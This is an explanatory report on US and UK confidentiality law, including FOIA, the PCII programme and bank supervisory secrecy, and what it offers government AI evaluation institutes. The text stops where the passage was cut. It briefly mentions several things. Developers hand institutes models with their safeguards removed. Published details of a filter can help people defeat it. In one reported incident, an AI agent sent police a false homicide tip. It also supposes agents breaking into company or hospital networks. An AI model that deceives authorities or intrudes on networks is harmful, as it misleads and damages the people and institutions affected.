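# Confidentiality rules of other regulators as models for government AI institutes

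## What developers give an AI institute and what protects it now

A government AI institute is a public body that evaluates advanced AI models, often before their developers release them. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute. Both depend on material that developers otherwise keep private, such as unreleased models and accounts of tests that went wrong. Other public bodies have long depended on company secrets too. Bank supervisors read banks' loan files, drug regulators receive clinical trial records, and the US Department of Homeland Security receives reports of weak points in power grids and pipelines. Each works under its own confidentiality rules, which differ considerably in what they forbid and whom they bind. These rules are possible models for the AI institutes, which still rely mostly on general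 law.

A company that hands over information is a *submitter*, and the public body that receives and holds it is a *custodian*.

### Two institutes without powers of compulsion

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the new name followed an executive order directing agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The institute's agreements with the large developers date from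 when it was still CAISI.

The institute's tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, according to its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first agreements, memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, by which time CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. None of this has a statutory basis. Bills to establish CAISI permanently in law had not passed by mid-2026, and the classified cyber assessments set up by an executive order in June 2026 are also voluntary, as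 the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains.

The UK institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It also lacks direct regulatory powers, but it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The two institutes have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and model testing, so a developer dealing with one has some reason to ask about the other.

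A developer that distrusts either institute can stop giving it information. Confidentiality terms are therefore part of what an institute offers in return for access, and an institute with weak terms may lose information that it has no power to demand.

### What developers hand over

The most sensitive item is often the model itself. NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, because when a model refuses dangerous requests, evaluators learn little about what it could do if someone got past the refusals. These versions may be more dangerous than anything the developer sells.

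Testing then produces results, such as the published chart in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The chart compares models on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model given a software vulnerability can build a complete working attack on it. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so the two institutes did not need confidential information from its developer. The same chart for an unreleased model would show competitors how it compares with other models.

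Details of safeguards raise a separate problem, because a description of how a filter works can also help people defeat it. NIST (2025) reported that CAISI and the UK institute found security issues in systems from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, and that the companies later published accounts of their improvements. Secrecy matters most between the discovery of a flaw and its repair. Once the developer has fixed it, publication may do more good than harm.

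Incident reports describe things that have already gone wrong. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) mentions an AI agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. A developer's internal account of such an event might contain the agent's logs, the engineers' first guesses at the cause and a lawyer's view of who is liable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that voluntary sharing quickly loses its value when companies fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. The Forum is an industry body whose members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, would benefit from the protections it recommends, but the incentive it describes is real.

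Two other kinds of material concern how a company builds its models. Algorithmic methods are techniques such as a change to the training procedure that reaches the same performance with half the computing power. Figures on the automation of AI research measure how much of the development work the company's own AI systems now do, such as the share of experiments that models design and run with little human help. Evaluators cannot get these figures by testing a finished model, so the developer has to supply them. The figures would interest rivals, investors and any official trying to judge whether progress is about to speed up. NIST's announcement of the 2026 agreements covers evaluations, "targeted research" and information-sharing in general terms, but does not mention automation figures.

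### The American default, step by step

Anyone may ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. The act covers only records that the agency has created or obtained and that it controls. If CAISI tests a model over a remote connection, the model stays on the developer's machines, so the act probably does not cover it. The test prompts, the scores and the correspondence with the company are ordinary agency records.

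An executive order of 1987 requires agencies to notify a company when a FOIA request covers the company's secrets, and to let it object before they decide whether to release them. If the agency rejects the objection, the company can sue to block the release, in what lawyers call a reverse-FOIA suit.

The argument is usually about Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from a person. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* traces the decades of difficulty over what "confidential" meant. From 1974, courts asked whether release would make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would cause the submitter substantial competitive harm. In 1992, the federal appeals court in Washington limited that test to information companies had to provide,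 in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*. Information a company gave voluntarily was protected as long as the company did not customarily publish it.

The Supreme Court discarded the harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much food-stamp money was spent at each participating store. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 retailers but withheld the spending figures. A trial court ordered it to release them, finding the predicted competitive harm speculative, and an appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3 (SCOTUSblog, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*). The Court read "confidential" in its dictionary sense of private or secret. Commercial information qualifies at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government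 has given some assurance of privacy.

An unpublished training method should easily meet the first of these conditions. Test results are less certain to meet it, because developers publish some of them in system cards, the documents that describe a model's capabilities and risks at release. A company cannot claim that published results are confidential, and a requester might argue that the company customarily publishes results of that type. The Department of Justice advises that the assurance may be express, for instance in a letter or a regulation, or implied by how an agency has treated similar records. The Court left open whether an assurance is necessary, which is a reason to settle the point by including one in the testing agreement.

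*Argus Leader* matters less for institutes that rely on voluntary submissions, because the 1992 rule from *Critical Mass* already protected those submissions. The records in *Critical Mass* were safety reports that a nuclear industry body had voluntarily given to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and they are a fairly close analogue to an AI developer's incident reports. The 2019 ruling in *Argus Leader* would matter much more if Congress made submission compulsory, because the harm test used to apply to compelled information.

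Harm may still matter under FOIA. The FOIA Improvement Act of 2016 allows an agency to withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. In a case about prototypes for a border wall, a federal court called the relation between the act and *Argus Leader* a novel issue and put off deciding it, in an opinion available from Justia. Labeling a record "confidential" may therefore not be enough to protect a developer.

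The words "obtained from a person" create another difficulty. If CAISI runs a test and records the score, the government has arguably produced that information itself. A report that reveals the developer's secrets may still qualify for protection, but whether a score alone would qualify is less certain.

Exemption 4 also only permits an agency to withhold information, and the prohibition on disclosing it comes from the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905), a criminal statute. A federal employee who discloses trade secrets or certain other confidential business information without legal authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of the job. Disclosure does not violate the act if a statute or a valid regulation authorises it. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that companies cannot sue under the act, although they can ask a court to set aside an agency's decision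 to release information.

Cooperative research agreements, under which a federal laboratory and an outside party each contribute staff, facilities or other resources to a research project, offer stronger protection. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, section 3710a(c)(7), bars the government from disclosing trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from its partner, whereas Exemption 4 lets an agency choose whether to withhold such information. The laboratory's director may also protect, for up to five years, information that the research generates, including by exempting it from FOIA, if it would have counted as confidential had it come from the partner. This largely closes the gap over CAISI's own test scores, but only temporarily and at the director's discretion. A 2021 amendment allows up to 30 years if the nature of the information means it could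 reasonably need longer protection to reach the market, and the statute gives nuclear technology as an example.

It is not clear how many developers have this protection. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, works with the institute under a cooperative research agreement. NIST called its 2024 arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda of understanding, and those of May 2026 simply "agreements". The statutory definition depends on what the parties contribute, so a testing agreement might meet it under another title. A developer would be better off having the agreement name the section than having to argue that the section applies after a request arrives.

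The United Kingdom's Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts information whose release would be an actionable breach of confidence (section 41). Subject to a public-interest test, it also exempts trade secrets and information whose release would prejudice commercial interests (section 43). The section 41 exemption is absolute under the act, although the law of confidence has its own public-interest defence.

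### What the rules leave open

These provisions mainly govern release to outsiders and have much less bearing on what happens to information inside the government. Exemption 4 contains no *use restriction*, a rule that limits what a custodian may do with information, as distinct from who may see it. Suppose a developer tells CAISI that one of the developer's agents broke into another company's network. FOIA does not stop CAISI from passing the account to an enforcement agency, or stop that agency from using it to open a case. The Trade Secrets Act punishes unauthorised disclosure, but it is a weak barrier to sharing between agencies on official business. A testing agreement could contain a use restriction, but its force would depend on the agreement's wording and on whom the agreement binds.

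Under the agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025, a company that receives safety information from another may use it only for listed purposes, including threat detection, incident response and better safeguards. General law does not require the government to limit its use of the information it receives in this way.

The worry is plausible, since a developer can evidently share confidential information with one government office while in open dispute with another. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, Tom's Hardware reported. Later that year the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and CAISI seems to have tested the technology days before it went offline. Transformer found little sign that the evaluations influenced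 the decision, so the episode doesn't prove that test results were used against a submitter.

*Onward sharing*, or passing information from the custodian to another agency, a contractor, a state or a foreign government, is already routine at CAISI. Evaluators from across government may take part in its tests, and an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce gives regular feedback. CAISI lists the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies as partners. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Information shared in these ways does not necessarily lose its protection under FOIA. The Department of Justice cites an earlier Supreme Court ruling that a statement can remain confidential even if the speaker expects a limited group to share it. But wider sharing increases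 the number of people who can act on the information or lose it.

FOIA expressly does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress, so a committee can request records that an institute could withhold from the public. In a lawsuit, a party can subpoena documents, and a judge who finds them relevant may order the institute to produce them under conditions that limit who sees them. Exemption 4 does not by itself create a privilege against such an order. The party may also seek copies directly from the developer.

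A company can normally keep its lawyers' advice out of litigation, but most federal appeals courts hold that if it voluntarily shows that advice to a government agency, it loses the privilege, at least for the advice it disclosed. If an AI developer gives CAISI its lawyers' analysis of an incident, future plaintiffs may therefore be able to obtain it too. A cautious company will send a less detailed report, and the institute will learn less about the cause of the incident.

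FOIA exemptions don't stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model with its safeguards removed, and the Trade Secrets Act, which penalizes employees who disclose secrets, does little against an intruder. General federal security rules apply to NIST's systems, but Section 3710a adds almost nothing to them. Its one instruction to safeguard sensitive information is a guiding principle for agencies whose laboratories are run by contractors, and NIST runs its own. None of the confidentiality provisions above gives a submitter automatic compensation after a breach.

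### Six questions for comparing custodians

The protections and gaps described so far suggest six questions that one can put to any custodian.

1. Can the public obtain the information? An exemption may bind the custodian or merely permit it to refuse, and it may lapse after some years.
2. Can anyone use it against the submitter? Secrecy does not settle this. A custodian can keep a report wholly secret and still fine the company on the strength of it.
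3. Who else may see it? The answer depends on the rules for onward sharing and on whether the original limits travel with the information.
4. Can a litigant or Congress obtain it? Both can act outside FOIA, so protection from them needs a separate basis.
5. What happens if it leaks? This includes the penalty for whoever was responsible and any remedy for the submitter.
6. What does the public eventually learn? A custodian may publish its findings, a summary or the underlying data, at a fixed point or never.

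How much each question matters depends on the material. With an algorithmic method, developers mainly fear that a rival will get it, so the first and fifth questions matter most. A developer with an embarrassing incident to report will look at the second and fourth. For a model stripped of its safeguards, the fifth is almost the only one that matters. Automation figures are awkward because nearly all six questions apply. Rivals could profit from the figures, officials could act on them, and the public has a fair claim to know at least the general trend.

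On the sixth question, CAISI became less open during 2026. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer, and by August members of Congress were asking why. The halt was not complete, since the joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared on 23 July. CAISI's page also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, another open-weight model from a Chinese company, and NIST has since announced key practices from CAISI on responding to incidents in training and evaluation. Neither FOIA nor the Trade Secrets Act requires CAISI to publish results for American developers' unreleased models on its own initiative. Exemption 4 has no fixed expiry date, so a result that qualifies for it can be withheld for as long as it remains confidential.

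## Critical infrastructure information: voluntary sharing in return for limits on use

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has a problem much like CAISI's. Private companies own a large share of America's *critical infrastructure*, meaning systems such as power grids, telephone networks and banks whose failure would badly damage security, the economy or public health. These companies know where their systems are weak, but they have good reasons not to tell anyone. Under the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, if a company voluntarily tells DHS about a weakness, the government keeps the information secret and accepts limits on how it may use it. Information that DHS has checked and accepted becomes Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII).

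Like CAISI's agreements, the programme is voluntary for companies. Unlike FOIA and the Trade Secrets Act, it has a legal restriction on how the information may be used. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, runs the programme. DHS issued the detailed rules in 2004 and 2006. CISA republished them in 2022 and described its changes in the Federal Register as editorial.

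### One submission, from arrival to storage

Suppose an electricity company discovers that an outsider could use a maintenance connection to open the circuit breakers in its substations. Its engineers write an assessment, and the company decides to send it to CISA's PCII Program Office.

The company must attach two statements. In the *express statement*, it says that it is submitting the information voluntarily and expects protection from disclosure under the 2002 act. In the other, an authorised person certifies that the information is not customarily public and gives contact details. A company can also report by telephone but must then send a written statement within 15 days, according to CISA's *Submit Critical Infrastructure Information (CII) for Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) Protection*.

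Protection begins when the office receives the assessment. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information*, the office must treat a properly submitted document as PCII until it makes a final decision on whether the document qualifies. If a statement is missing, the office tells the company within 30 days, and the company has another 30 days to supply it. The office also acknowledges each submission within 30 days and gives it a tracking number that stays with the document.

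The programme manager, a federal employee at CISA, then validates the assessment by deciding whether it meets the legal definition. The rules set no deadline beyond "as soon as practicable", but a delay does the company little harm because the assessment is presumed to be protected in the meantime.

If the manager's initial view is unfavourable, the office must notify the company, which has 30 days to explain why the information qualifies. The company can withdraw the submission at any point before the final decision. It can also say whether, if the decision goes against it, the office should return the assessment, destroy it, or keep it without the act's protections. If the company does not answer, the office returns the assessment, or destroys it if returning it is impractical. A company can therefore find out whether the programme will accept a document without leaving an unprotected copy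 with the government. Under ordinary FOIA procedure, a company that loses the argument over Exemption 4 has no such option, and the document remains an agency record.

If the assessment passes, the office marks it as PCII. The marking refers to FOIA's Exemption 3, which covers records that another statute keeps secret. Under that exemption, the agency doesn't have to argue about what "confidential" means in Exemption 4 or whether it can foresee harm from release. The rules also treat information as business-sensitive even if nobody could show that releasing it would substantially harm the company's competitive position.

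The validated assessment then goes into a searchable digital library, according to CISA (2024). CISA limits access to government employees and contractors who complete annual training, have homeland security responsibilities and need the particular information for their work, according to its *PCII Program Frequently Asked Questions*. Contractors and state or local employees must also sign a non-disclosure agreement.

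The limits still apply when the information is shared or reused. Anyone who uses PCII to write a new document has to mark that document too. A state government that receives the assessment normally agrees in advance to use every available legal defence against disclosing it, and it needs the electricity company's written consent before passing it to anyone who is not already authorised. Within the federal government, the programme manager decides which agencies receive the assessment, and the company cannot veto that decision.

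Protection has no end date. The manager can remove it only if the company asks in writing or the office finds that the information was customarily public when the company submitted it. A vulnerability that the company repaired ten years ago can therefore still be secret.

### What the government and litigants may not do

The act's protections, in section 673 of title 6 of the U.S. Code, exempt a voluntary submission, including the submitter's identity, from disclosure under FOIA. If DHS passes the information to a state or local government, no state or local disclosure law can force that government to release it.

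Section 673 also bars government bodies and third parties from using the information "directly" in a civil action under federal or state law without the company's written consent, provided that the company submitted it in good faith. Validation conclusively establishes good faith. CISA's rules define direct use to include evidence at trial and requests for documents before trial, whether or not the government is a party to the case. Because the bar covers only direct use, a plaintiff injured in a blackout could not show a jury the submitted assessment, but might be able to question the engineers about the faulty connection.

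Federal employees may use or disclose the information only for the purposes of the act. These include the security of critical infrastructure, analysis, warning, recovery and any "other informational purpose", a phrase vague enough to cover many uses. The regulation is stricter, and bars an agency that receives PCII from using it, directly or indirectly, for any "collateral regulatory" purpose unless both the programme manager and the company consent in writing. If an official at an energy regulator reads the assessment, for example, the regulator cannot build an enforcement case on it without that consent.

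A developer reporting an incident to CAISI would want this protection most, and general law does not provide it. But its clearest wording is in the regulation, not the statute, so DHS could weaken it through rulemaking without an act of Congress.

Submitting information under the act does not waive any privilege or other legal protection the information already has, such as trade secret protection. The electricity company could include its lawyers' view of who would be liable for a blackout and keep the right to withhold that view in court. It would probably lose that right if it voluntarily showed the analysis to another agency.

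When an agency is deciding a case, its rules may require officials to put on record what one party tells them privately. PCII is exempt from those rules.

The government may still use PCII to warn other companies or the public about a threat, as long as it takes appropriate steps to hide the source and any proprietary details. For example, other utilities might learn that intruders can reach circuit breakers through a certain kind of maintenance connection, but not which company reported it.

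### What falls outside the protection

The act protects only voluntary submissions. Under the U.S. Code's definition, a submission is voluntary if DHS has not exercised legal authority to compel it, even if DHS had that authority. Other agencies' powers don't affect this part of the test, so a company can voluntarily give DHS a document that another regulator could demand or has already demanded.

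However, giving the document to DHS does not release the company from its duty to the other regulator, because under section 673 a voluntary submission does not count as compliance with any other reporting requirement. For example, a chemical plant that is legally required to report its emissions must still do so even if it has already given DHS the same information.

The definition also excludes information that a company submits, or that an agency relies on, as a basis for granting a licence or permit, and information submitted during regulatory proceedings. The statutory exclusion names no agency, but the regulatory version, in eCFR's *§ 29.2 Definitions*, mentions only information that the company previously submitted to DHS, and it defines a regulatory proceeding as one in which DHS is the adjudicator. If a nuclear operator gives a security study to its licensing authority and then sends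 it to DHS, the submission to DHS would seem to be voluntary under the regulation but may not be under the statute. If a court found that the two conflict, the statute would prevail.

In lawsuits under the securities laws, the definition of "voluntary" also excludes documents that accompanied an offer of securities and certain filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission or bank regulators, so a company cannot use the programme to withdraw a statement it made to investors.

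Federal employees can disclose PCII without the submitter's consent to further a criminal investigation or prosecution. The regulation extends this to investigations by foreign governments if a federal law enforcement official coordinates the disclosure. Employees can also give PCII to either house of Congress, to committees acting within their jurisdiction, and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. An employee who uses one of these exceptions must notify the programme manager in writing at the same time, but the rules do not require anyone to notify the submitter.

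The company would have little recourse if an agency broke the rules. Under section 674, the act creates no private right to sue, so the company could not bring a claim under the act if a regulator used the company's assessment against it. It might still challenge a planned release in a reverse-FOIA suit, because such suits rest on a different statute. Otherwise it would depend on the government to discipline or prosecute its own staff.

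### Whether a company can use the act to hide damaging facts

Congress made the act much broader than the White House had proposed. The President's version would have exempted information on "infrastructure vulnerabilities or other vulnerabilities to terrorism" from FOIA, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). The House Select Committee on Homeland Security extended the exemption to a new category, critical infrastructure information, and added some of the protections that industry representatives had sought. The category includes information about past operational problems and their repair, if they relate to an attack on a system or its incapacitation.

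One objection to such broad protection is that a company with neglected equipment could send DHS its own damning inspection report, then tell regulators and injured customers that the report was protected.

Section 673(c) deals with most of this objection. It leaves any government body or third party free to obtain the same information by another lawful route and to use it in any way the law permits. If a state inspector visits the electricity company's substations and finds the faulty connection, the inspector can act on it even though DHS holds an assessment of the same fault. A regulator with the power to demand the company's own copy can still demand it. A 2012 amendment made clear that the permitted uses include whistleblower disclosures by federal employees. CISA tells submitters that protection applies only to the copy the government holds.

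The regulation's definition of direct use in a civil action is hard to reconcile with this, because it extends to "drafts or copies of PCII retained by the submitter". Read literally, it would prevent a plaintiff from using the company's own copy in court, which is close to what the objection predicts. CISA's guidance supports the opposite reading, and a court could also find that section 673(c) overrides the definition. Until a court decides, a company can at least argue for keeping its own copy out of a civil trial.

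Section 673(c) is also weak in practice because an outsider has to know that there is something to look for. DHS may know about a dangerous fault at a named plant but be unable to share that knowledge with the plant's regulator for use in enforcement. If the regulator later finds the fault, it may have to prove that its inquiry did not start from the protected file, and the regulation does not explain how.

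Section 673(c) helps other agencies only if they have another way to get the information. Power companies face inspectors, reporting duties and licensing authorities, so a regulator can often get the facts without DHS. AI developers face fewer such requirements, particularly on internal matters such as the automation of their research. If Congress copied the clause into a law on AI evaluations, other agencies would keep their access in principle but have few ways to get the information in practice.

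A lawsuit against a California county came close to testing the objection. In June 2006 the California First Amendment Coalition, which campaigns for open government, asked Santa Clara County for its digital map of land parcels. The county was selling the map, and the coalition estimated that the parcel data alone would cost about $250,000. The county refused, and in the lawsuit that followed it argued that federal law prohibited disclosure because DHS had validated the map as PCII. The map showed the route of water lines from the Hetch Hetchy reservoir, which the county described as a possible terrorist target.

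In *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court of Santa Clara County*, a California appeals court rejected the federal argument without deciding whether the act overrides state law (McAdams, 2009). The act prohibits disclosing information under state law if it has been "provided to" a state or local government. Santa Clara had made and submitted the map itself rather than receiving it from DHS, so the prohibition did not apply. Under the court's reading, the act protects PCII held by a government that receives it, but the submitter's own copy keeps whatever status it had before.

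The court also pointed out that the county's position would have defeated the county's own aims. If the map in its offices had been PCII, federal law would have allowed the county to use it only for the act's narrow purposes. But the county had signed agreements to supply the map to 18 entities, three of them outside government.

The security argument also failed under state law. An expert for the coalition explained that the map showed the strips of land where the water authority had rights, not the exact position of the buried pipes. The trial judge had found that some of the information in the map, such as the assessed value of a family home in San Jose, had nothing to do with critical infrastructure. The judge also thought that the county had seized on the water lines "belatedly" as a basis for the PCII designation. *Santa Clara County Releases Its Geodata* (2009), from the Wisconsin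 State Cartographer's Office, reports that the county later released the data.

The case is good evidence that submitting a document does not make every copy secret, but it is weaker authority for private companies. The decision comes from a state appeals court that knew of no earlier case interpreting the provision, and it concerned a public body with a duty to open its records. The court did not have to decide whether a plaintiff in a civil suit could use the copy a private company had kept.

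### Few submissions in the first two years

DHS opened the programme in February 2004 and had received six submissions by May, according to Route Fifty's *Response slow to DHS protected info sharing* (2004). The programme manager said this was not necessarily bad news, because his office had feared that industry would overwhelm it with documents on the first day.

OMB Watch, a group that monitored government openness, had to go to court to get even basic figures, as it describes in *DHS Finally Speaks on CII*. The documents it obtained showed that DHS had received 29 submissions, approving 22 and rejecting seven. Most submissions were only a few pages long, but one had more than 300.

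GAO's *Information Sharing* (2006) reports that the total had reached 289 submissions by January 2006. DHS had validated 266, rejected 14 and was still considering eight, and a submitter had withdrawn one. The rejection rate was about 5%, compared with 24% in OMB Watch's smaller and presumably earlier count. Submitters may have learned what the office wanted, or the office may have become less strict. The rejected submissions generally lacked an express statement or did not meet the definition of critical infrastructure information.

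The government had made little use of what it received. GAO found that DHS had not issued any advisories, alerts or warnings based on PCII. The National Security Agency had used the information once, in an investigation, and an official there said it had been of some value but had not changed the conclusions. DHS's intelligence analysts did not consider it essential, because they worked on immediate threats and PCII mostly described vulnerabilities.

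The protections also seemed to persuade some people to share information. Officials in DHS's cybersecurity division told GAO that one submission had been important for investigating an incident and that the owners would not have provided it without the act. In another case, a state refused to share information with the federal emergency agency unless the agency could protect it. The state sent it through the programme, and the agency used it to develop general advice on dam security, which it presented at a workshop. Both accounts come from the recipients, and two cases are too few to show how often the arrangement works.

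Companies gave GAO several reasons for not submitting information. DHS had not specified what information it needed or how it would use it, and the benefits of taking part were uncertain. Submitters could not control which federal agencies saw their documents, and no court had yet upheld the protections. Some companies wanted to report to agencies they already knew and trusted, but the Department of Defense, for example, could not receive information from its suppliers and protect it as PCII.

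Only some of these complaints concern the law itself. Strict limits on use were not enough to attract companies that did not know what DHS wanted or what they would get in return. This suggests that better confidentiality terms would work best for CAISI if it also told developers clearly what it wanted and gave them something useful, such as test results they could not easily produce themselves.

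GAO's figures are poor evidence of how companies use the programme today, because they are two decades old and cover less than two years under provisional rules. DHS has since changed at least one feature that GAO criticised. GAO later marked as implemented its recommendation that DHS consider giving submitters more control and letting them submit through other agencies. The programme manager can now appoint *designees*, federal employees at other agencies who receive submissions on CISA's behalf. The manager can also approve a type of information in advance, so that submissions of that type count as validated on arrival, without individual review.

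### Could an AI developer use the programme today?

A developer that gives information only to CAISI gets no protection under the 2002 act. The act's definition of a "covered Federal agency" includes only DHS, and CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce. CAISI could not fix this by forwarding the information to CISA, because CISA does not accept submissions from federal bodies.

The designee arrangement might provide a way round this. If CISA's programme manager appointed someone at CAISI as a designee, a developer could give a qualifying report to that person and it would legally count as submitted to DHS. GAO described an early example of a similar partnership, in which a food safety centre at the Food and Drug Administration planned to ask dairy facilities for information on the security of the milk supply. The facilities would submit it to the PCII office for validation, and the centre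 would then receive it for analysis. By 2006 the centre and the state of Maryland were the only two bodies that had fully qualified to store PCII.

CAISI could follow the same course without new legislation if CISA agreed. CAISI's staff would need training and would have to show that their work included homeland security responsibilities. That should be possible for evaluators who study cyberattacks on infrastructure, but harder for those who study how quickly AI is automating research.

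A more serious obstacle is that the information must relate to the security of critical infrastructure or of a *protected system*, which is any service, system or process that directly or indirectly affects the viability of a critical infrastructure facility. The definition expressly includes software, so an AI model that a grid operator uses to balance electricity supply could be a protected system. Test results showing that outsiders can manipulate that model would probably qualify, but similar results for a model that only writes marketing copy probably would not.

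Incident reports vary in the same way. If a developer's agent breaks into a hospital network, the developer's report describes an actual computer attack on what is plausibly critical infrastructure. A report on the false tip that an AI agent sent to Philadelphia police is a less clear case, because police services are important to public safety but the tip did not obviously attack or disable their systems.

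Cyber evaluations are harder to classify. Suppose CAISI finds that an unreleased model can discover and exploit a flaw in software that controls water pumps. The definition covers the details of that flaw because they concern a critical system's ability to resist attack. But the model's average score on ExploitBench contains very little information about any particular piece of infrastructure. A score that CAISI produces raises a further difficulty, because federal bodies cannot submit information. The developer could submit its own results, and documents that CAISI derived from them would carry the PCII marking, but a score that CAISI obtained independently would not qualify just because it matched the developer's.

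A developer's training methods would rarely meet the definition. The programme also protects additional material reasonably necessary to explain critical infrastructure information, so a developer could describe part of a method if the description helped CISA to understand a vulnerability. It could not submit its whole training process on that basis. A model with its safeguards removed would rarely qualify either, because although it may be capable of attacking power grids, submitting it does not report a weakness in a grid.

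Figures on the automation of AI research are the least likely to qualify. The share of experiments that a company's models run by themselves does not describe an attack, a vulnerability or an operational problem in critical infrastructure. A developer could argue that faster AI research will eventually produce greater threats to infrastructure, but that reasoning would cover almost any fact about the company. The argument would be stronger if the government designated AI itself as critical infrastructure, as some have proposed. Even then, the figures would have to concern the security of the developer's systems, and a measure of research productivity does not concern security in any ordinary sense.

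New reporting laws could also affect eligibility, because a report that DHS compelled would not be voluntary. If Congress instead let Commerce compel reports, a developer might still submit a copy to DHS voluntarily, but that would not protect Commerce's copy. Licensing advanced models would create more uncertainty, because the statute excludes information that supports a licence, but the regulation seems to apply that exclusion only to DHS's own decisions.

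### The 2015 act on cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is narrower. It covers *cyber threat indicators*, such as the address an intruder is working from or the method the intruder used to get past a security control, and measures for defending against such threats. A developer that caught criminals using its model to break into computer networks could share the signs of their activity under this act.

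The 2015 act shields companies that follow its procedures from lawsuits over the sharing itself, whether with the government or with other companies, which the PCII programme does not do. Like the 2002 act, it exempts submissions from FOIA, preserves existing privileges and limits what the government may do with the information. Permitted uses include cybersecurity, responding to specific threats of death or serious injury, and prosecuting certain crimes.

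The 2015 act would be no more useful than the PCII programme for most of what CAISI receives, because a training method or an automation figure is not a cyber threat indicator. The act is also temporary. Congress set it to expire on 30 September 2025 and later extended it to 30 September 2026, so a company would have to check that Congress had renewed it again before relying on it for new submissions. Sections 671 to 674, which govern PCII, have no expiry date.

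## Bank supervision: compelled access and secrecy on both sides

Banks can't refuse to be examined. Federal law lets examiners inspect all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath, and examiners have similar powers over the other banks that federal agencies supervise. The information a supervisor collects or produces when it examines a bank is called *confidential supervisory information* (CSI). Unlike companies that submit information under the PCII programme, banks get no promise that the government will limit its use of what they provide. The secrecy rules bind banks as well as their supervisors.

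Three federal agencies do most bank supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises the companies that own banks, along with state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises most of the remaining state-chartered banks. Each agency has its own confidentiality rules, and in 2026 all three were reconsidering them.

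### How an examination produces CSI

Suppose a bank has put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds. If interest rates rise, the bonds will lose value, and the bank could lose heavily if it had to sell them quickly to repay depositors. Examiners ask for the bank's forecasts, the minutes of its risk committee and a list of its largest depositors, and then interview the managers responsible. Examiners also look well beyond the accounts. *In Re Subpoena Served Upon the Comptroller of the Currency* (Ginsburg, 1992), an appeals court opinion that the OCC still cites, mentions security systems, internal reporting and even the quality of the managers.

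The examiners then write a report and rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They also issue findings, often called "matters requiring attention", which describe weaknesses the bank must correct. The bank answers with a plan, and the examiners return to check on it. Hare, Steelman and colleagues (2026) report in *Bank Regulatory News And Trends* that the OCC and the FDIC recently finalised new standards for issuing these findings.

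Most problems end with this exchange. If the bank and its examiners cannot agree, more senior agency officials take over. Formal orders are rare. Ginsburg notes that the OCC issued 83 cease-and-desist orders in 1991 while supervising about 3,800 national banks. That is about one order for every 46 banks, at a time when many American banks were in trouble.

Nearly all the documents that bank supervision produces, including examination reports and supervisory letters, are confidential supervisory information (CSI). The Federal Reserve's definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020), covers information that it creates or obtains for supervision, investigation or enforcement, and anything derived from or related to that information.

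The bank's copy of a document it wrote for its own business purposes is not CSI, but the Federal Reserve's copy is. The bank may therefore show its bond forecast to anyone. However, if the minutes of a board meeting summarise the examiners' criticism of that forecast, that part of the minutes is CSI even in the bank's copy.

### Why the bank may not talk either

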